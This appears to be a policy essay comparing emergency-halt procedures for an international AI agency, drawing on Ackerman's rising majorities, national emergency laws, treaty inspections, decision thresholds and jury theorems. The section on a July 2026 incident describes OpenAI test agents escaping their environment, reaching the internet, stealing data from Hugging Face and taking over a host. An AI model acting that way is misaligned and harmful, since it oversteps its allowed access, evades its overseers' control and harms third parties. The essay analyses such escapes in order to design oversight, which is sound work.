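Ackerman notes that rising majorities also give the government a stronger motive to hide its mistakes, since it has more people to persuade. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document. An AI agency would have the same problem. A director-general who needed 12 votes out of 15 to renew a halt might play down a test suggesting the alarm was false. The treaty could give governments that voted against the halt the same access to the evidence as those that voted for it.

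Neither AI treaty draft forbids a director-general to reissue an emergency change after it expires. A rule in one of Ackerman's footnotes would close this gap by lowering the majority needed for a new emergency only gradually after the old one ends. If the majority required for renewal had reached 80 percent, a new declaration would also need 80 percent at first, then 70 percent after two months, and progressively less after that. An AI agency should probably apply this rule only to a new halt based on the same facts as the old one. Otherwise, if a model broke into a hospital's computers a week after its halt expired, halting it again would require the higher majority.

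Ackerman doesn't insist on the numbers. He wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details".

### South Africa's two steps

South Africa had already enacted a shorter scale of rising majorities. Under section 37 of its constitution, which appears in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*, a state of emergency lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60 percent. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote.

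The Assembly has 400 members, so the thresholds are 201 and 240 votes. Ackerman pointed out that the African National Congress had won 266 seats in 1999, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without help from any other party. In 2024 it won only 159, so the same rule is now a serious obstacle to a long emergency. An AI council would have a similar weakness if one alliance held most of the seats.

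During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Africa's government avoided section 37 by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law. It used that law to impose a national lockdown. The law lets a minister extend a state of disaster by a month at a time by publishing a notice, and this one lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. The *Disaster Management Amendment Bill* (Parliament of South Africa, 2021), introduced by an opposition politician, would have applied section 37's time limits and votes to states of disaster.

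If an AI treaty put strict limits on emergency halts but none on safety inspections, an agency could keep a site closed for "inspection" for as long as it liked. The limits should therefore apply to any order that stops work, whatever the agency calls it.

### Repeated renewals in France and the United States

France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. Under a 1955 law, the government could maintain the emergency for 12 days on its own authority, but extending it further required an act of parliament. Parliament extended it six times, by between two and about seven months each time, and it lasted almost two years, until 1 November 2017.

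The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. By May 2016 interest had faded, and the third passed by 46 to 20 in a chamber of 577. That was just under the 70 percent of votes cast needed at the third step of Ackerman's scale, so the extension would have failed under his rule, though the government would probably have brought in more deputies if it had needed them. On 14 July, President Hollande said the emergency would end that month. Hours later, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. A week after the attack, the Assembly extended the emergency again by 489 votes to 26.

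A rising majority might therefore have interrupted France's emergency for a couple of months but would hardly have prevented its return. Ackerman allows for this, since he expects 80 percent support to last only if terrorists keep striking. The vote in May also shows why the required majority should be a share of all members, as in South Africa, because otherwise a small minority can renew a measure when most members stay away.

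In the United States, the president can renew an emergency without any vote. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue. Presidents had declared roughly 90 emergencies under the act by 2025, and around 50 were still in force. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest of these in November 1979, after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

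Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, it had to change the procedure so that the president could veto its decision. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two thirds required. Congress therefore needs a supermajority to end an emergency against the president's wishes, but the president can continue one alone.

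These emergencies have seriously affected individuals. The lawyer David Cole noted in The New York Review of Books that President Bush declared one twelve days after the 2001 attacks and used it to freeze people's assets without charges, hearings or trials.

France and the United States both set expiry dates for emergencies, but these did little to limit how long the emergencies lasted. How strictly a sunset clause limits an emergency depends on the procedure for renewal. The American record suggests that if the head of an AI agency could renew her own halts each month, some would last for decades.

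### The scale on a council of 15

The table applies Ackerman's percentages to all 15 members of the council in the book's draft treaty, assuming that the first approval lasts two months.

| Vote | Time since the first approval | Share needed | Votes needed | Smallest bloc that can end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | None | More than half | 8 | 8 |
| First renewal | 2 months | 60 percent | 9 | 7 |
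| Second renewal | 4 months | 70 percent | 11 | 5 |
| Third and later renewals | 6 months or more | 80 percent | 12 | 4 |

A bloc of five members can end a halt at the second renewal, after four months, and a bloc of four can do so at the third, after six months. They wouldn't have to vote against the halt, since abstaining or staying away would be enough. The council's five permanent members could therefore end a halt after four months without allies. The United States would need four other governments to join it at four months, but only three at six months.

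Rising majorities would make no difference in MIRI's two-country council, because any threshold above one half requires both countries' votes. Either government could end a halt at the first renewal vote.

Under the book's draft treaty, an emergency change to the rules has no expiry date once the council has confirmed it, so the council has much less reason to reconsider. Ackerman's scale would suit a long halt better in one respect, because the losses from a halt also grow over time. A leading American developer that stood idle for six months could lose its whole lead over Chinese companies, if MIRI's estimate of that lead is right.

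But his periods are too long for the start of an AI emergency. The director-general might act alone for three days instead of a week, and the first approval might last two weeks instead of two months. A shorter first period would limit the harm from a false alarm, although the council would have to meet more often.

### What Ackerman's critics argued

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, objected that Ackerman's emergency powers would be too broad and would end too soon. Much of the work that prevents terrorism is dull and continuous, such as translating documents and sharing information, so brief, sweeping powers don't help much. They also argued that his emergencies wouldn't be very short. If attacks came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule.

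Tribe and Gudridge also worried that each renewal vote could harden opinion instead of prompting second thoughts. Research on group decisions suggests that people who broadly agree tend to become more extreme as they deliberate, and that some members hide their doubts as a consensus grows. Tribe and Gudridge admitted that nobody could know in advance whether this would happen. The risk may be lower in a council of governments, since its delegates vote on instructions from home, but those governments can still follow one another.

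Other critics doubted that the scale of rising majorities would last. In the United States it would have to be an ordinary statute, and Minow (2006), in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*, observed that Congress could repeal the requirement by a simple majority as soon as it became inconvenient. This objection is strong against an American law but weaker against a treaty, because the book's draft lets any member state block an amendment, so a bare majority of the council could not change its own voting rule.

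Minow also used recent history to question whether time calms people down. Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the 2001 attacks, with expiry dates on some of its new surveillance powers. When it renewed the act in 2006, it made all but two of those powers permanent. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that Ackerman's own diagnosis rules out his remedy, because politicians who exploit panic as readily as Ackerman believes would have little reason to limit their own powers first.

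Ackerman's trigger for an emergency is also hard to apply to AI. He would allow one only after an actual attack, because security services can always produce a secret report of some looming danger. If the danger was that people would permanently lose control of a system, an AI agency would have to act earlier, on warnings that would sometimes be wrong.

### A danger that does not fade

Rising majorities make sense for a crisis that passes. Ackerman assumes that the authorities are confused at first and then gradually catch up with the terrorists, so they need their special powers less. But a model's weights don't change in storage, so if tests in March show that a model can break out of its test environment, it will still be able to in September.

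Suppose 11 of the 15 council members support a halt throughout. The halt passes the confirmation vote and the first two renewals, then fails the third by one vote, even though nobody has fixed the model. The developer only had to keep the support of four governments and wait six months. A state-backed company could easily do that, and because it would know the date in advance, it would have little reason to spend money on safeguards.

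This is a serious objection, but it applies only once the agency knows that the model is dangerous. In the first days it usually won't know, and Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, has a good answer for that stage. He imagines an unknown virus escaping from a laboratory in New Mexico. The neighbours are probably healthy, but no test can detect an infection for 60 days, so the authorities quarantine them all. The quarantine ends after 60 days because the authorities can then find out who is infected, even though the virus is as deadly as before.

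He similarly argues that his 45-day limit on detention forces officials to look for evidence, and that if they still have none at the end, there is probably none to find. An AI agency could match the first period of a halt to the time its testers need. If they can examine a saved copy of the model in ten days, the agency has little excuse for a first order that lasts two months.

People may also reduce some of the danger themselves. If a model is dangerous mainly because it can find flaws in widely used software, the software's makers can fix those flaws during the halt. But a fixed schedule is a poor way to predict when they will finish.

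### Rules and findings that outlast the order

An agency that has confirmed a danger could replace its emergency order with an ordinary rule, for example that no developer may run such a model without specified safeguards. If ordinary rules needed two thirds of the council (ten votes), the 11 governments in the example could adopt one before the third renewal. The rising majorities would then set a deadline for finishing the normal procedure, in which the developer could see and answer the evidence. The rule would also cover the developer's competitors.

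When France let its state of emergency lapse in 2017, a new counter-terrorism law made milder versions of several emergency powers, including house searches and restrictions on suspects' movements, part of ordinary law. Supporters could call this a proper return to normal procedure, while critics saw it as a permanent emergency under another name. An AI agency could face the same criticism if it replaced an expiring emergency order with a lasting rule. It would have a better defence if the rule needed more votes than the first emergency order and was based on tests that outsiders had checked.

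Another solution is to separate the end of the order from permission to restart. The order would still expire, but the developer could not resume work until independent testers found that it had fixed the fault, so it would gain nothing by waiting the order out. American regulators treated the Boeing 737 MAX this way, and the aircraft stayed on the ground for 20 months.

A halt could last forever if lifting it required proof that an advanced model is safe, because no test can yet provide that proof. The finding should therefore concern the particular fault that led to the halt. If a model reached the internet through a badly configured server, the testers would check whether that route was closed and whether the model could find another under the same conditions. They would also need a deadline, say 30 days after the developer submits its repair. If they missed it, the developer could begin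 a supervised restart.

A council could also apply the rising scale only while the danger remained unproven. If independent testers reproduced the dangerous behaviour, renewal would need only eight votes until the developer offered a credible repair, and then the scale would start again. The 11 governments in the example could therefore keep work halted for as long as necessary once the danger was proven. A halt based on one ambiguous log would still become harder to renew every two months. This would give the testers great influence, so the developer's government and its rivals would both want a say in choosing them.

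## The procedures compared

The table sets the main emergency procedures side by side. "The book's draft" is the treaty that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Evidence needed | Vote | Time limit | If nobody decides | Duration | Review | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on Fable 5 | Commerce Department | None disclosed | None | Reportedly 90 minutes to comply | Model stays online | 19 days | None known | Once |
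| EU restriction or recall | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | None | None | Model stays on sale | No fixed end | EU courts | None known |
| Miotti's draft, national halt | Each state | Development is dangerous | None | None stated | Work continues | Not stated | Not stated | Draft only |
| Book's draft, rule change | Director-general | Inaction is a security risk | None, then a majority of those voting | Immediate | Old rule returns after day 30 | 30 days unless confirmed | Council | Draft only |
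| MIRI's draft, rule change | Director-general | Inaction is a security risk | None (a veto may apply), then both countries | Immediate | Old rule returns after day 30 | 30 days unless confirmed | Council | Draft only |
| Pause order in both drafts | The agency | "Worrisome" behaviour | None stated | None | Training continues | Until the agency is satisfied | None stated | Draft only |
| WHO emergency | Director-General | Extraordinary event that may spread abroad | None; experts advise | None | No emergency | Advice lasts 3 months, renewable | Expert committee | 9 |
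| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member state | A stated suspicion | 31 of 41 to stop it | 12 hours | Inspection goes ahead | 84 hours inside | Council, afterwards | 0 |
| Test-ban inspection | Any member state | Monitoring data or technical intelligence | 30 of 51 to approve it | 96 hours | No inspection | 60 days, extendable | Council | Not in force |
| Nuclear special inspection | The IAEA | Existing information is inadequate | None; Board can demand access | None | No access without consent | Not fixed | Board, then Security Council | One demand on an unwilling state, refused |
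| Seabed council order | Council, usually on expert advice | Threat of serious harm | Two thirds, and no chamber opposed | None | Work continues | No limit | Seabed Disputes Chamber | Apparently 0 |
| Seabed Secretary-General's measures | Secretary-General | Incident that threatens serious harm | None | None | No measures | Up to 90 days | Council | At least once |
| UN terrorism sanctions | A government | Statement of reasons | One objection blocks | Normally 10 working days | Name goes on the list | Until removal | Ombudsperson | Often |
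| Iran snapback | A participant in the deal | Belief in a serious breach | 9 of 15 and no veto to prevent it | 30 days | Sanctions return | No limit | None | Two attempts, one effective |
| US market circuit breaker | Automatic | 7 percent fall | None | Immediate | Trading stops | 15 minutes | Working group, later | 4 in March 2020 |
| French state of emergency | Government | Imminent danger | None, then parliament | 12 days | Emergency lapses | 2 to 7 months per extension | Parliament | Six extensions, 2015–2017 |

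### Fast powers and their limits

None of these procedures combines a decision within a day, binding force over a major power and a record of use. The WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency in hours, but his recommendations are not binding. A circuit breaker stops trading at once, but only for 15 minutes at the first threshold. A challenge inspection is binding and opponents have 12 hours to stop it, but no government has asked for one in almost thirty years.

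The American directive on Fable 5 shows that an emergency power can be both fast and forceful. But the US government was dealing with a company on its own territory and needed no other country's agreement. UN terrorism sanctions are also forceful and often used, and they target people and groups with no seat on the committee. Agencies have had less success against governments. North Korea turned the inspectors away, and Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions on Iran.

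The target's power therefore seems to matter more than the speed of the procedure. Who can invoke the procedure also matters. Officials at the WHO, the IAEA and the Seabed Authority have used their own emergency powers, while governments have been slow to use theirs against other governments.

The sample is small, and some powers may be unused because nobody has needed them. For example, commercial seabed mining hasn't begun. Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that governments accept a quick decision more readily if it is mild, brief or aimed at somebody else.

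### The Hugging Face attack under four procedures

The time limits in the table start only when somebody begins the procedure. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how much time can pass before then. No agency existed at the time, and OpenAI had no duty to report to one, so the following reconstruction assumes an agency that can halt tests as well as training runs, and a company that passes on each signal immediately.

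This comparison assumes that a director-general needs an hour and a half to decide, and that American officials need two and a half hours to enforce an order under any of the procedures. Under the red-light rule, a proposed halt goes ahead after 12 hours unless 12 of the 15 council members vote against it. Under the majority rule, the council votes after 24 hours, and eight votes are enough to approve a halt. The dates of the signals come from OpenAI's technical report, and all times are in UTC.

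| Signal | What the agency would have had to know | Director-general's halt | Red-light halt | Majority halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: alert about agents scanning the network | That the agents' message board was dangerous | 27 or 28 June | 27 or 28 June | 28 or 29 June |
| 5 July: intruders have administrator access to a server | That OpenAI's agents were responsible and would soon restart | 5 or 6 July | 5 or 6 July | 6 or 7 July |
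| 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the internet | What OpenAI's network logs contained | 8 July, 04:06 | 8 July, 14:36 | 9 July, 02:36 |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses an attack | Whose agents they were | No known target | No known target | No known target |
| 19 July, 12:03: new alert inside OpenAI | Which test had caused it | 19 July, 16:03 | 20 July, 02:33 | 20 July, 14:33 |

The table has no column for US-Chinese unanimity because that procedure has no deadline. The two governments could act as fast as the majority if they agreed within a day, but a US refusal would prevent a halt.

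The agents had internet access for more than 76 hours before they first took data from Hugging Face, at 04:38 on 11 July. If the agency had seen them connect, even the majority vote would have begun a halt two days before they took the data. The agency would have gained far more from access to the logs than from a faster vote.

On 19 July, speed mattered more. The director-general's order would have taken effect 94 minutes before OpenAI began stopping the tests itself, while both council procedures would have taken effect only after the company acted. Her order would still have come after the agents had started reading 956 stored secrets, by 14:43, and gained full control of a host machine, at 15:59. It could have prevented them from creating an administrator account at 16:48. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

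A halt could have started at these times, but somebody would still have had to order it. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and a director-general would have needed a good reason to overrule them. A different team had seen forbidden internet access in May, which was a good reason, but the agency would have had to connect the two reports.

The best time to order a halt was probably 5 July. Responders had found an unauthorised user account and software that let an intruder run commands on the server. A halt would have disrupted little work, since OpenAI had already taken the server offline and did not resume its cyber tests until 7 July. But a 72-hour order would have expired on 8 July, and the agents later escaped through a separate flaw that nobody had yet discovered. The halt might only have postponed the attack unless the order required OpenAI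 to cut the agents off from the internet completely before restarting.

A unanimity rule would probably have made no difference in early July, because the United States would have had to agree to stop an American company's safety test over a danger the company itself had not recognised. It might have agreed after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, but OpenAI had already blocked the test by then.

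An agency that relied on public information would have fared worst. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. The public account also kept changing. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's fuller account of 27 July added findings about customer content, and that later edits corrected the stated length of the attack. On 30 July the company corrected its statement about a third party's role. An order issued in the first week would have needed amending at least once.

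### When a halt is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *H* the extra harm if it is real and nobody stops it, and *C* the cost of a needless halt. On average, halting costs (1 − *p*) × *C* and carrying on costs *p* × *H*. Halting is therefore better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often have to decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) credits it to work by Pauker and Kassirer almost fifty years ago.

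Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless five-day halt costs $50 million and a real danger would do $5 billion of harm. The agency should then order the halt if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 50 / 5,050, or about 1 percent. If the harm would be only $200 million, the threshold rises to 20 percent.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain before they start chemotherapy. An AI agency could likewise pause a run for a few hours on weak evidence, but would need much stronger evidence to close a laboratory.

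In practice, nobody can reliably estimate how much harm losing control of an AI system would cause. Nixon and colleagues suggest starting with the probability of danger instead and asking how much worse a missed danger would have to be than a needless halt to justify halting. At 20 percent, it would have to be at least four times as bad, and at 6 percent about 16 times. A council could debate that ratio without agreeing on a figure for either loss.

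The formula is less helpful when the possible harm is enormous. If *H* were $10 trillion, a probability of 1 in 200,000 would justify the same five-day halt. Almost any alarm might pass that test, and if the agency stopped work every week, companies would soon start hiding their alarms.

Officials may not follow the formula. In *How do physicians decide to treat* (2014), Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practising doctors, written cases that included the recommended threshold. The participants prescribed treatment less often when its benefits were smaller relative to its harms, as the formula predicts. But a model that also allowed for intuition and regret explained their choices better. A director-general might similarly fear the blame for a needless halt more than the blame for waiting, even if waiting was riskier.

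### The cost of waiting for better evidence

The agency can also wait a day while testers examine a saved copy of the model. Suppose their test is always right, but a real danger would do $200 million of damage during that day. Waiting costs *p* × $200 million on average, so an immediate five-day halt is better only if *p* exceeds 50 / 250, or 20 percent.

The agency could also pause the run only for the day of the test. If a needless one-day pause costs $10 million, then once *p* exceeds 10 / 210, or about 5 percent, pausing is better than testing while the run continues.

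Real tests make mistakes, which weakens the case for waiting. Suppose the test misses one real danger in ten and wrongly flags one harmless project in ten as dangerous. An immediate five-day halt would then be better than letting the run continue while waiting for the result if *p* exceeded about 6 percent, because the test might wrongly clear a dangerous run. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* makes a similar comparison for doctors, who treat at once above a certain probability and order a test below it.

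### How often each voting rule gets it right

Suppose every council member judges independently and is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the danger is real. The last column uses the same invented costs, assumes a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and leaves out the cost of delay.

| Rule | A justified halt happens | A needless halt happens | Average cost of errors per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
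| One official decides | 80% | 20% | $109 million |
| 8 of 15 must approve | 99.6% | 0.4% | $2 million |
| 10 of 15 must approve | 93.9% | 0.01% | $31 million |
| 12 of 15 must approve | 64.8% | Under 0.001% | $176 million |
| 12 of 15 must vote to stop it | Over 99.9% | 35.2% | $16 million |
| Both members of a two-country council must approve | 64% | 4% | $182 million |

The two-country figures are 0.8 × 0.8 and 0.2 × 0.2. The simple majority does best because mistakes cancel out across many independent opinions. Requiring 12 votes, the last step on Ackerman's scale, blocks almost as many justified halts as the two-country rule does.

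The red-light rule allows many more needless halts than majority rule, but it acts 12 hours sooner. With a 10 percent chance of real danger and $200 million of damage a day, acting sooner prevents $10 million of damage on average, which is not quite enough to offset the additional needless halts. If the damage exceeded about $270 million a day, the red-light rule would be the better choice.

### Fifteen governments reading the same memo

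The majority's excellent record depends on the assumption that members judge independently. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the assumption usually fails because voters who share evidence tend to be right or wrong together, even if they vote in secret and never speak.

Suppose the secretariat's memo is sound in 80 percent of cases and misleading in the rest. Each member is right 95 percent of the time after a sound memo but only 20 percent after a misleading one, which is still 80 percent overall. But the majority now approves about 80 percent of justified halts and 20 percent of needless ones, so the 15 governments do no better than one official and take a day longer. A second memo from a separate team of testers might improve the decision more than extra council members would.

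Members may also vote against their own judgement. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models a juror who knows that, under a unanimity rule, her vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict. She may conclude that the others have seen signs of guilt, and so vote to convict despite her doubts. Juries can then convict many innocent defendants and acquit many guilty ones. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested this with groups of three and six people. Many did vote against their own information under unanimity, but the groups' decisions did not fully match the theory.

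National interest is probably a bigger problem than this kind of reasoning. If the United States always protects American companies, MIRI's council will never approve a halt against them, even a justified one. A council of 15 is less vulnerable to this. If the United States and four allies always vote against a halt, three rivals always vote for it, and the other seven members judge independently, a halt needs five of those seven votes. It would get them in about 85 percent of justified cases and 0.5 percent of needless ones.

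*When Consensus Acquits* argues that if somebody can bribe or pressure judges, a unanimous verdict may be weaker evidence than a divided one. So if all 15 governments approved a halt using evidence from one rival state, the reviewer should examine that evidence especially carefully.

### Outvoting a major power

These percentages measure how often a council would order a halt, but the government hosting the data centre still has to enforce the order. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join an AI agreement only if it suits their security and economic interests. The same interests will affect whether a government complies with a vote it has lost.

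Governments often avoid such votes. In April 2026, several countries objected to Iran's nomination for a post at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they formally dissociated themselves from the decision instead of calling for a vote (UN News, 2026). This was harmless in a dispute over a conference post, but if the United States dissociated itself from an order to halt an American training run, the run would probably continue.

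The halting formula can allow for disobedience. If the order has a chance *s* of being obeyed, it prevents only *s* × *H* of the harm on average, and the threshold becomes roughly *C* / (*C* + *s* × *H*). In the example with $5 billion of possible harm, a one-in-ten chance of obedience raises the threshold from 1 percent to about 9 percent. The agency would need better evidence against a government that was likely to ignore the order, and that evidence would probably be harder to get.

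In any single case, a majority vote may be no worse than a veto, because a government willing to defy an order would have vetoed it anyway. The greater danger is that an outvoted government leaves the treaty. Inspectors would then lose access to its data centres, and the agency might not learn of the next emergency there.
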